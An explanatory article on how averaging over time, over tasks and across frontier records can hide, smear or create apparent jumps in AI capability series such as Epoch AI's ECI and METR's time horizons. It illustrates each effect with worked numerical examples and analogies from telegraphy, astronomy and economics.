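# Detecting sudden capability jumps in coarse, averaged benchmark series

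## What a capability series records and what counts as a jump

Researchers usually track progress in artificial intelligence by testing successive models and plotting the results by date, generally each model's release date. These dated measurements form a capability series. People often use such charts to see whether progress has suddenly sped up. The charts are poorly suited to this because their makers average the underlying results several times before plotting them, which can make an abrupt or brief change look gradual or disappear.

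The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how an average can almost completely hide a jump. Before 1858, a message could cross the Atlantic no faster than the ship that carried it, and the voyage took over a week. That year, the cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. It worked for about a month, and according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the next working cable came eight years later. Suppose a historian records only the average delivery time for each decade. If we count each ship crossing as exactly one week, the average for the 1850s is 166.7 hours with the cable and 168 hours without it, a difference of less than 1% (own arithmetic).

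### From a single answer to a point on a chart

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, and the usual score is the share that a model gets right. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, has about 16,000 questions, so a model that can suddenly answer 160 more of them gains one percentage point (own arithmetic). The score rises by the same amount whether those questions all belong to one subject that earlier models could not do at all or are spread across the whole test.

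The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*). The table of results behind such an index is missing many entries. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs (own arithmetic).

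Many charts then drop most of the models and show only a frontier series, which keeps a model only if it beats every earlier one. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after February 2024 the lead on the ECI changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate, a frontier series gains roughly two points a quarter, which leaves little data for detecting a change within a few months.

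Keeping only records also changes the shape of a series. A record never gets worse, so if the historian of the telegraph had kept record times instead of averages, the cable's 16 hours would have stood from 1858 onwards even though the cable broke. A record can jump even when the underlying technology improves steadily. On Grace's reading, this happened with aeroplanes, which got faster year by year but lacked the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the quickest liner, so years of steady improvement entered the record all at once.

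Some charts group results by month, quarter or year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) does this for computer chess, with one point a year showing the rating of the best program in December. A program that took the lead in spring and lost it in autumn does not appear in the series.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI rests on one equation. For a given model and a given benchmark,

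score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and has the shape of a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. Well below that point every model scores near 0%, and well above it every model scores near 100%, so a benchmark separates models only around the middle of its curve. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model.

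The slope sets how quickly the score rises through that middle range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35 more. The same gain in capability can therefore look like a jump on ARC-AGI but a gradual rise on WeirdML.

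C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Epoch AI estimates them together from the scores, relying on models that were tested on several of the same benchmarks. A benchmark is estimated to be harder if capable models do badly on it, and a model is estimated to be more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, which matters for detecting jumps because it means the fit isn't biased toward smooth progress over time. New results can slightly change the capability estimates for older models.

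In November 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that this shifted the index by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The new version cannot handle benchmark scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on which replacement values are used.

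The score on the left of the equation is a benchmark average. The equation comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that normally works with answers to single questions, but for many benchmarks Ho and colleagues could get only the overall score. The fit therefore has no information about how results varied within a benchmark. The benchmarks' weights are also somewhat accidental. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model had answered anything differently.

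The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and multiplying them all by 10 while dividing every slope by 10 leaves α(C − D) unchanged. The predicted scores are the same in both cases, so researchers have to fix the scale by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

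Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values meaningless, but differences between models and changes in the slope of the trend are meaningful. It also says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measures of AI progress, questions this because the scale's spacing comes from modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where the gap between 115 and 130 need not represent the same increment of intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100.

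### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on many of the tasks, estimates the length of the rest, and gives the model the same tasks. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and mostly fail at long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with one parameter for its position and one for its steepness. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the human labour that a model can replace half of the time, not how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

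This number is also a rough average, taken over about 170 tasks in the original study. In late 2025 METR estimated it at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, mainly because they span such a wide range. GPT-2 managed tasks of perhaps a second. On a linear axis with one centimetre to the hour, it would sit about three thousandths of a millimetre above zero (own arithmetic), and every early model would be indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the doubling from 2 seconds to 4 takes up as much room as the doubling from 2 hours to 4. Growth by a constant factor becomes a straight line, as in METR's long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. The scale also suits the errors, which have historically been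 a factor of about two in each direction.

The ECI and the time horizon are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability scores to the logarithm of the horizon and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

### Steps, accelerations and transients

The word "jump" covers three kinds of change, which differ in what happens afterwards. A step is a sudden, lasting change in level that leaves the growth rate unchanged. An acceleration is a lasting change in the growth rate, with no sudden change in level. A transient is a short-lived change in level or growth rate. In the invented series below, progress is 1 point a quarter until a change occurs in quarter 3.

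| Quarter | No change | Step | Acceleration | Transient in growth rate | Transient in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 3 | 103 | 107 | 104 | 105 | 107 |
| 4 | 104 | 108 | 106 | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | 105 | 109 | 108 | 109 | 105 |
| 6 | 106 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 106 |
| 7 | 107 | 111 | 112 | 111 | 107 |
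| 8 | 108 | 112 | 114 | 112 | 108 |

Both transients last two quarters. The burst of faster growth, at 3 points a quarter, leaves the series 4 points higher for good. The short-lived rise in level leaves nothing, and from quarter 5 the figures are the same as if it had never happened. (In a frontier series the fall would be invisible: 108 would stand as the record through quarter 8, and the chart would show a jump followed by a stall.)

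The burst and the step are hard to tell apart because they differ only in quarter 3, when the burst is at 105. An observer who measured only in the even quarters would record 100, 102, 108, 110 and 112 in both cases. The acceleration rises more slowly at first, reaches the same value as the other two in quarter 6 and exceeds them after that.

For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. That was more than the earlier trend would have predicted, but as Bogaart and colleagues point out, it is "just one data point". It is like the quarter-3 row of the table without the rows that follow. The result is consistent with a step, the start of an acceleration, or a lucky set of benchmark results.

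### Measuring a jump in years

ECI points also don't show how large a jump is. AI Impacts works around the lack of a unit by measuring a discontinuity as the number of years by which progress arrived ahead of the previous trend. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units represent 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Rescaling the measure by a factor of ten would not change the answer. By this method, the 1858 telegraph cable was a 2,085-year discontinuity in the speed of a short message, although it hardly moved the ten-year average.

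The "previous rate" is the weak point because it depends on a researcher's judgment. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that a researcher decides at each data point whether the trend so far is linear or exponential and where it began. The choice of trend can greatly change the size of a discontinuity. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier ships better. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word "robust" for discontinuities that a researcher judged to be a clear departure from an established trend. If nothing happens for a century and the century's expected progress then arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero, because progress has only caught up with the trend.

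AI Impacts applied the measure to 38 trends (37 in Grace's introduction). Twenty of them contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and twelve contained a robust one of more than a hundred. Ten events accounted for these large robust discontinuities, among them the first nuclear weapons and the Pyramid of Djoser. Grace also noticed that the growth rate changed sharply at some point in 15 trends, and that in 14 of them the change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, real jumps often combine a step with an acceleration, and the table's neat columns are an idealisation.

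These frequencies do not carry over to technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for discontinuities. It gathered about ninety suggestions from a public bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for abrupt graphs, and chose among them without a formal procedure. It describes the result as a loose upper bound.

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of more than ten years. This is only weak evidence of smooth progress, because ten years is a very large threshold for AI. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.55 of their units a year, so ten years of progress would be 5.5 units, about twice the distance between WinoGrande's difficulty and GPT-5's capability (own arithmetic). Even a jump worth one year of progress would be important. In the chess series, the 2008 point was four years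 ahead of the trend, and Grace mentions it only because the rest of the series was so smooth.

### How to judge a method that looks for jumps

Jumps of a year or less are small enough to be hidden by measurement error, so a method for finding them needs testing. Testers add a change of known size and date, called an injected change, to simulated or real data and check whether the method finds it. Power is the share of series with a change in which the method reports it. The false positive rate is the share of series without a change in which the method reports one. If a method reports a change in 80 of 100 series that have one and in 10 of 100 that don't, its power is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%.

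Neither power nor the false positive rate is much use alone. For example, a method that always raised the alarm would have perfect power but a false positive rate of 100%. Power also depends on the size of the change, so a method that reliably detects a doubling of the growth rate may miss a 20% increase.

Detection delay is the time between a change and the first date at which the method reports it. A more sensitive setting generally shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a delay of two to three months came with an average false positive rate of 38%. The delay is easy to overlook in hindsight because a breakpoint, the date at which a fitted trend changes level or slope, can fall well before anyone could have detected it. Ho and colleagues, for example, date an acceleration to the spring of 2024 using data that includes models from the following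 year and a half.

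## How averaging over time hides or reshapes a jump

Whether a method can detect a jump depends largely on how big the jump is compared with the noise, the random error in each measurement. Averaging over time reduces the noise, but it also shrinks the jump, especially if the jump is brief. An annual average can therefore make a lasting change easier to detect and a two-month change almost impossible to detect.

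### A short rise inside a long average

Suppose a capability series has one value a month, and for L months its values are δ points above the trend. An average over w months that covers the whole episode contains L raised values and w − L ordinary ones, so it rises by δL/w. If the monthly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, they partly cancel, and the error of the average is σ/√w. Dividing the rise by the error gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

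(δL/w) ÷ (σ/√w) = (δ√L/σ) × √(L/w)

The first factor, δ√L/σ, is the ratio for an average over exactly the L raised months. The second, √(L/w), is the factor by which a longer window reduces that ratio, so a window four times as long as the episode halves it.

In an invented series with a trend of 1.2 points a month and monthly noise of 2 points, capability rises 6 points above trend for two months and then falls back (all figures for this series are own arithmetic). The trend is realistic because Epoch AI puts the growth of the ECI frontier since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

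| What the average covers | Rise in the average | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two raised months | 6 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| One raised month | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| A quarter with both raised months | 4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| A quarter with one raised month | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| A calendar year | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

If the episode falls inside one quarter, it moves that quarter's mean by 4 points. If it straddles two quarters, it moves each mean by 2 points, and neither shift stands out any more than the shift in the annual mean does. Annual means usually rise by 14.4 points, so on an annual chart the episode would appear as a rise of 15.4 points followed by one of 13.4.

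A ratio of 1.7 is weak evidence, especially after a search through several years of data for anything unusual. According to *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020), the largest ratio that pure noise produces among all w-month windows in a long series of n months is about √(2 ln(n/w)). For two-month windows in five years of data, that is 2.6, well below 4.2. For annual windows it is 1.8, but the formula overstates the figure when there are only five averages, so a direct calculation is safer. If no jump occurred in five years, there is about a 19% chance that at least one annual mean would be 1.7 noise units above a known trend, and a less than 0.1% chance that any two-month window would reach 4.2.

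Radio astronomers have the same problem when they look for bursts that last a few thousandths of a second. *Systematic performance of the ASKAP Fast Radio Burst search algorithm* (2023) calculates how search software for an Australian radio telescope responds to artificial pulses of known width. The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when the averaging window is as wide as the pulse, and it falls with the square root of the mismatch in either direction. A pulse with a ratio of 50 in a matched window would have a ratio of 25 in a window four times too wide or four times too narrow (own arithmetic). A window that is too narrow preserves the pulse's full height but averages out less of the noise.

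*Searches for Fast Radio Transients* points out that a faint, broad pulse with a large enough total area can be easier to detect than a sharp, narrow one. In the invented series, a 3-point rise lasting eight months would have the same best ratio as the 6-point rise lasting two, but it would move the annual mean by 2 points instead of 1 and still have a ratio of 3.5 after annual averaging.

The best window is therefore as long as the change itself, but nobody knows that length in advance. *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for methods that compare the data just before and just after each date. If the window is too wide, neighbouring changes can mask each other, and if it is too narrow, the method leaves out useful data. The paper's method searches over many window lengths.

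Engineers call an average over time a low-pass filter because it lets slow variation through and removes fast variation. *Is binning always sinning?* (Morello, Dyrek and Changeat, 2022) gives the exact loss for a sine wave. Averaging over a time Δt multiplies the height of a wave of period P by sin(x)/x, where x = πΔt/P. The paper applies this to the slow change in brightness of a planet and its star over an orbit, where averaging over a tenth of the orbit lowers the wave by only 1.6%. By the same formula, annual means would shrink a ten-year cycle in the pace of AI progress by 1.6% and a two-year cycle by 36%, and would remove a one-year cycle completely (own arithmetic).

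### Steps that fall late in the year

A lasting change can't vanish in this way, but calendar averages can make it look like a different kind of change. Suppose the 6-point rise is a step on 1 October of year 3. Only three months of that year have the higher score, so the annual mean rises by 6 × 3/12 = 1.5 points in year 3 and by the other 4.5 points in year 4.

| Year | Mean without the step | Mean with the step | Change from the year before |
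|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| 2 | 114.4 | 114.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 128.8 | 130.3 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 143.2 | 149.2 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 157.6 | 163.6 | 14.4 |

At the end of year 4, an analyst would see annual gains of 14.4, 15.9 and 18.9 points, which look like a gradual acceleration. Only the return to 14.4 in year 5 contradicts this. If the same step had come on 1 January, all 6 points would have appeared in a single year's gain. In *The Effect of Averaging Variables*, Watkins notes that a lasting disturbance that begins in January counts twelve times as much in that year's average as one that begins in December.

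An economy's annual growth rate compares one year's average output with the previous year's, so part of it reflects growth that happened before the year began. Economists call this the carry-over effect. The ECB's *The carry-over effect on annual average real GDP growth* (2010) reports that average euro area output was 0.5% higher in 2008 than in 2007, although growth within 2008 was −0.1%. The whole increase came from the level output had already reached by the end of 2007.

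Quarterly data have the same flaw on a smaller scale. Forsells and Gareis (2022), in *Carry-over effects and intra-quarter GDP growth*, used monthly indicators to break down the euro area's 0.2% growth in the third quarter of 2022. They estimated that 0.3 percentage points carried over from the second quarter and that output fell by 0.1% within the third.

The ECB's calculation would also show that the acceleration in the table is false. In December of year 3, the series is at 141.4, which is 11.1 points above that year's mean. The year 4 mean is only 7.8 points above the December level, as in an ordinary year, so all the extra growth in year 4 is carry-over. But this calculation needs the December value, which a chart of annual means doesn't contain.

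Reporting a single date each year, such as the end of December, would keep the October step in one piece. However, each value would have the full 2 points of noise, and a two-month rise in spring would be missed, as in the December chess ratings.

### Moving averages turn steps into ramps

A moving average recalculates the mean each month over a sliding window. A trailing 12-month average spreads a 6-point step over a year, adding half a point each month. The apparent growth rate rises from 1.2 points a month to 1.7, stays there for twelve months and then returns to 1.2. An analyst looking at the chart halfway through the ramp could easily mistake the step for an acceleration of about 40%.

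A centred average uses as many months after each date as before it. It therefore starts to rise about six months before the step, which makes progress seem to speed up too early.

Averaging makes a brief rise look smaller and longer. The two-month rise lifts a trailing 12-month average by half a point in its first month and by 1 point in its second. The average stays 1 point high until the first raised month drops out of the window. In total, the rise affects the average for 13 months.

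In *Binning is sinning*, Kipping (2010) found the same distortion in the dip in a star's light when a planet crosses in front of it. If the light takes 30 minutes to fade and the telescope averages over 30 minutes, the fade appears to take an hour. The depth of the dip is unaffected as long as its flat bottom lasts longer than the averaging time (ignoring that stars look darker towards their edges). In one of Kipping's simplified calculations, overlooking the averaging made the star's estimated density too low by a factor of nearly ten.

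Kipping's remedy is the rule "Don't fit an unbinned model to binned data," which means averaging the model in the same way as the data before comparing them. A test for a 6-point October step in annual means should check for extra gains of 1.5 and then 4.5 points in successive years, not a single gain of 6.

A better choice of weights can't avoid the trade-off between noise and sharpness. The textbook chapter *Moving Average Filters* explains that a plain average leaves the least random noise of any linear filter for a given sharpness of edge. Averaging 100 points cuts the noise by a factor of 10 but spreads every edge over 100 points. Other filters, such as the Savitzky–Golay smoother, keep more of a peak's height but leave more noise.

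A moving average preserves an acceleration better than it preserves a step. If growth doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 points a month, the slope of a 12-month trailing average rises gradually over the next year and is then exactly 2.4 points a month. This makes the change harder to date, but the new growth rate can still be read from the average.

### The gap between two models

Even an unaveraged series has limited resolution in time, because capability is measured only when there is a new model to test. A change between two releases could have happened at any point in the gap.

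Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, at 136.6 on the ECI, and o1, released on 17 December, at 142.7. Growth of 14 points a year would account for 3.7 points of the 6-point rise over the 96 days between them (own arithmetic). The other 2.3 points could come from a sudden jump at any point between the releases, slightly faster growth throughout, or measurement error, since the 90% interval for o1-mini alone runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

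The next two records show how uneven a frontier can look from one model to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 2.0 points after 104 days, and o3 added another 2.4 points 16 days later, so the growth rate between successive records rose roughly eightfold (own arithmetic). This is weak evidence of a real change of pace, because the uncertainty intervals for the two models' scores overlap, and moving a release by a few weeks would have changed the result.

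Progress is even harder to date when one model leads for a long time. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The frontier therefore provides almost no information about when other developers made their progress during GPT-4's lead.

### What a frontier series does to a spike

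Because a frontier series can't fall, it stays at the highest value of the two-month, 6-point rise until the trend catches up. At 1.2 points per month, that takes 6 ÷ 1.2 = 5 months. The table uses the invented series without noise.

| Month | Monthly value | Last record carried forward | Interpolated between records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.2 | 101.2 | 101.2 |
| 2 | 108.4 | 108.4 | 108.4 |
| 3 | 109.6 | 109.6 | 109.6 |
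| 4 | 104.8 | 109.6 | 109.8 |
| 5 | 106.0 | 109.6 | 110.0 |
| 6 | 107.2 | 109.6 | 110.2 |
| 7 | 108.4 | 109.6 | 110.4 |
| 8 | 109.6 | 109.6 | 110.6 |
| 9 | 110.8 | 110.8 | 110.8 |

The spike has become a step followed by a five-month plateau. From month 9 the frontier is the same as if the spike had never happened.

Most AI models don't lose capability after release, so a spike like this is more likely to be an unusually favourable measurement. The frontier preserves the error in the same way. It also favours such errors, because a model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest scorer among five equally capable models will on average score 2.3 points above its true level, and the highest among ten will score 3.1 points above it (own calculation, assuming independent, normally distributed errors). A burst of new releases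 can therefore raise the frontier even if none of the new models is better than earlier ones.

Analysts who want a value for every day also have to decide how to fill the gaps between records. They can carry the last record forward as a flat line, which correctly shows the best available score on each day. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares the data in four ways, including this one. Another of the four draws a straight line from each record to the next, because with flat lines a faster pace of releases automatically looks like faster progress.

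For example, if every new model lies exactly on the trend of 1.2 points a month and models come out every six months, the flat line is on average three months out of date, or 3.6 points below the trend. If models start coming out every two months, the average shortfall drops to 1.2 points. The daily series then gains 2.4 points relative to the trend, although capability is still growing at the same rate (own arithmetic). Straight lines between the same models would lie on the trend throughout.

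Interpolation has its own problems. It produces values that no model had reached, such as 110.6 in month 8 of the table, when the best model so far had scored 109.6. It also turns a real step into a ramp across the gap before the new record. With three months between records, a 6-point step would look like three months of growth at 3.2 points a month. The interpolated values also depend on the next record, so nobody could have calculated them at the time, and a test of detection delay that used them would give the method data that was not yet available.

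Carrying records forward is safer for studying delay, but it works poorly with methods that look for steps, because every new record creates a step. If models that follow the trend arrive every three months, the daily series jumps by 3.6 points each time, and a real 6-point step would appear as one 9.6-point jump among many smaller ones. Neither option adds measurements, so a record that stands for seven weeks becomes 49 daily values based on only one or two models.

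### Averages whose changes are correlated

Many statistical tests assume that errors are independent, so that an unusually large rise in one period does not help predict the change in the next. Averaging can break this assumption even when the original changes were independent.

The standard example is a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous value plus an independent random change. Holbrook Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, dealt with what happens when someone groups such a series into periods and averages each one. Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, gives the result. If each period contains m values, the correlation between one change in the averages and the next is

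(m² − 1) / (2(2m² + 1))

The correlation between consecutive changes in the averages is 1/6 when each average covers two values (m = 2) and 0.247 when monthly values are averaged into years (m = 12). It approaches 1/4 as m grows. Changes more than one period apart are uncorrelated.

The two-month case shows where the correlation comes from. Let e₂ be the random change in month 2, e₃ the change in month 3, and so on. The mean of months 3 and 4 exceeds the mean of months 1 and 2 by ½e₂ + e₃ + ½e₄. The next change in the averages is ½e₄ + e₅ + ½e₆. Half of e₄ appears in both because a lasting gain in month 4 raises the second average partly and the third fully. Random gains throughout the series are split this way, as the October step was. If the monthly changes are independent and each has a variance of 1, the shared part gives a covariance of ¼, each change in the averages has a variance of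 3/2, and the correlation is ¼ ÷ 3/2 = 1/6.

A correlation of 0.25 between successive annual gains makes good years cluster. If the random changes follow a normal distribution, an above-average gain is followed by another one 58% of the time instead of 50%. Over a long series, the correlation makes the uncertainty of the average gain about 22% larger than it would be if the gains were independent. A test for independent data, used to check whether growth was faster in the second half than in the first, would then have a false positive rate of about 11% instead of the intended 5% (own arithmetic).

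Moving averages are far worse because their windows overlap. Two successive 12-month averages share eleven months of data, and if the underlying series is a random walk, successive monthly changes in the average have a correlation of 11/12. The same 5% test, applied to a long series of these changes, would give a false positive more than half the time (own arithmetic).

Averaging also makes a random walk look less variable than it is. *Temporal aggregation of random walk processes and implications for economic analysis* (Ahmad and Paya, 2020) derives exact variances for averaged series and for series sampled at intervals. For a monthly random walk, changes between annual averages have about two thirds of the variance of changes from one December to the next (own calculation).

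Exchange rate forecasts show how averaging can mislead researchers. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) tests forecasts of monthly average rates against two simple rules. One predicts that next month's average will equal this month's average, and the other that it will equal the last daily rate. For exchange rates between pairs of currencies, forecasts built from daily or end-of-month data beat the first rule almost everywhere, but there is little evidence that they beat the second. Most of their apparent skill came from knowing the rate at the end of the month, which the monthly average had concealed.

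Working's result applies to AI progress only so far as progress consists of random gains that last. Temporary measurement errors push the correlation between successive changes down, because a score that is too high in one period is usually followed by a smaller rise, or a fall, in the next. Franses shows that a mixture of lasting and temporary shocks makes this correlation negative, reaching −0.5 if all the shocks are temporary. A capability series probably contains both kinds. Longer averaging periods shrink the temporary errors and leave most of the lasting gains, so they should bring the correlation closer to Working's 0.25.

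### When averaging helps

Averaging is most useful for lasting changes in noisy data. If the analyst knows the trend and has subtracted it, comparing one month before the 6-point step with one month after gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.1. The ratio rises to 3.7 with three months on each side and to 7.3 with twelve. For a 2-point step, the ratios are 0.7, 1.2 and 2.4, so only the longest comparison has much chance of finding it.

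The window doesn't have to line up exactly with the step. With calendar-year averages, the October step still produces an extra 4.5 points between year 3 and year 4, and the ratio is 5.5. Detection is delayed, though, because a comparison that uses the twelve months after the change isn't available until a year later. By then a two-month episode would have shrunk to 1 point and a ratio of 1.2.

Averaging may lose almost no information about smooth changes. Morello and colleagues generated 2,700 artificial brightness curves, averaged them over intervals of up to two hours, and checked how precisely they could recover the original wave. In the most extreme case, where the interval was one sixth of the orbit, the uncertainty grew by about 4% for the wave's height and 6–7% for its timing. If a real acceleration unfolds over several years, quarterly averages should preserve nearly all the evidence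 for it.

All these gains require errors to be independent from month to month, and errors in capability series may not be. A flawed benchmark, for example, can distort the scores of every model tested on it for a year. If every pair of monthly errors in the invented series had a correlation of 0.5, averaging twelve months would reduce the noise from 2 points to 1.5, rather than to 0.6 (own arithmetic). Morello and colleagues also simulated noise that persisted for minutes at a time, and found that averaging the data first did essentially nothing to reduce the uncertainty. Fits that treated the noise as independent gave error bars that were much too small, even when the averaging interval was far longer than the noise persisted.

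## How averaging over tasks and the choice of scale hide or create jumps

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks even before anyone groups results by month or year. Suppose a test has 40 tasks, and a new model succeeds on two of them 95% of the time, up from 5% for its predecessor. If nothing else changes, the average score rises by 2 × 90 ÷ 40 = 4.5 points. If each score has 2 points of noise, as in the invented series above, the difference between two scores has 2.8 points, so the signal-to-noise ratio is only 1.6. If the model had improved as much on ten tasks, the average would have risen by 22.5 points, with a ratio of 8 (own arithmetic).

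### Staggered steps add up to a slope

If a different one of the 40 tasks makes this leap each month, the average climbs from 5% to 95% in a straight line over 40 months, although no task improved gradually. Real transitions would be less evenly spaced. If they happen at random, at an average rate of one a month, the monthly gain has a mean of 2.25 points and a standard deviation of 2.25 points, so the curve is bumpy. With 400 tasks and an average of ten transitions a month, the mean gain is the same but the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points (own arithmetic). A larger benchmark therefore looks smoother even if every task changes just as abruptly. A jump in a large average usually means many tasks changed together, for example because a new training method helped with all of them.

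Real tasks seem to behave somewhat like switches, in that a given model tends to either complete or fail each one consistently. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, most of which the models had attempted several times. If every run were an independent draw, with a probability of success that depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. So a model that succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks mostly completes some of them reliably and fails others reliably, rather than having an even chance on each. These results don't show how quickly a task goes from reliable failure to reliable success across generations of models.

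A single skill can improve much faster than the average as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) looked at three-digit addition in models with different numbers of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Meanwhile the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly.

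The two results are compatible because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which consists of sums. Suppose one symbol in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a three-digit addition. A model that guesses at random among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on that symbol, while a model that can add has a loss of almost zero. Learning to add would lower the average loss by about 0.00002 (own arithmetic).

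*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a simple mathematical model of this effect. In it, a language model learns discrete skills, and skill i matters for a share pᵢ of the text. The loss is roughly the sum of pᵢ over the skills the model hasn't learned. If the shares fall off steeply and the model learns the most common skills first, the total loss can decline smoothly while each skill appears suddenly. For example, if pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss (own arithmetic). This result depends heavily on the assumption that skills are all-or-nothing, which needs separate evidence.

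### All-or-nothing scoring turns gradual gains into jumps

Scoring can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, so a model has to get every step right. If an answer takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Three-step answer | Ten-step answer |
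|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 75% | 42% | 6% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 85% | 61% | 20% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the per-step score from 80% to 95% raises the ten-step score from 11% to 60%. Each row adds 5 points to the per-step score, but the ten-step score in the last column rises by 3, 5, 9, 15, 25 and then 40 points (own arithmetic). Someone who saw only that column would probably conclude that progress was accelerating.

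Counting a task as correct only if every step is correct can also hide a real jump in a weak model. If the model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, its score on ten-step tasks rises from 0.1% to 3%, which is about three more correct answers on a 100-question test.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) reports a possible case of this. The benchmark has 100 questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs, which take up to seven steps to solve. Son, Ko and Choi plotted the scores of 19 models against the amount of computation used in training. Scores were close to zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and rose sharply beyond that. For each step, they then fitted a straight line to the results of all but the five best models and extrapolated it. The lines predicted how those five would do at every intermediate step but not at the last one, which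 in the zodiac questions is a simple division. Since division is hardly a new ability for a large model, they suspect that errors had built up over the earlier steps.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Son and colleagues excluded models based on their scores, which tends to make the fitted line too flat, and each half of the benchmark has only 50 questions. The size of the score differences is at least consistent with the explanation. On the zodiac questions, the weakest model in their published results scored 2% and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, scored 56%. If every question had seven equally hard steps, these scores would correspond to per-step accuracies of 57% and 92% (own arithmetic).

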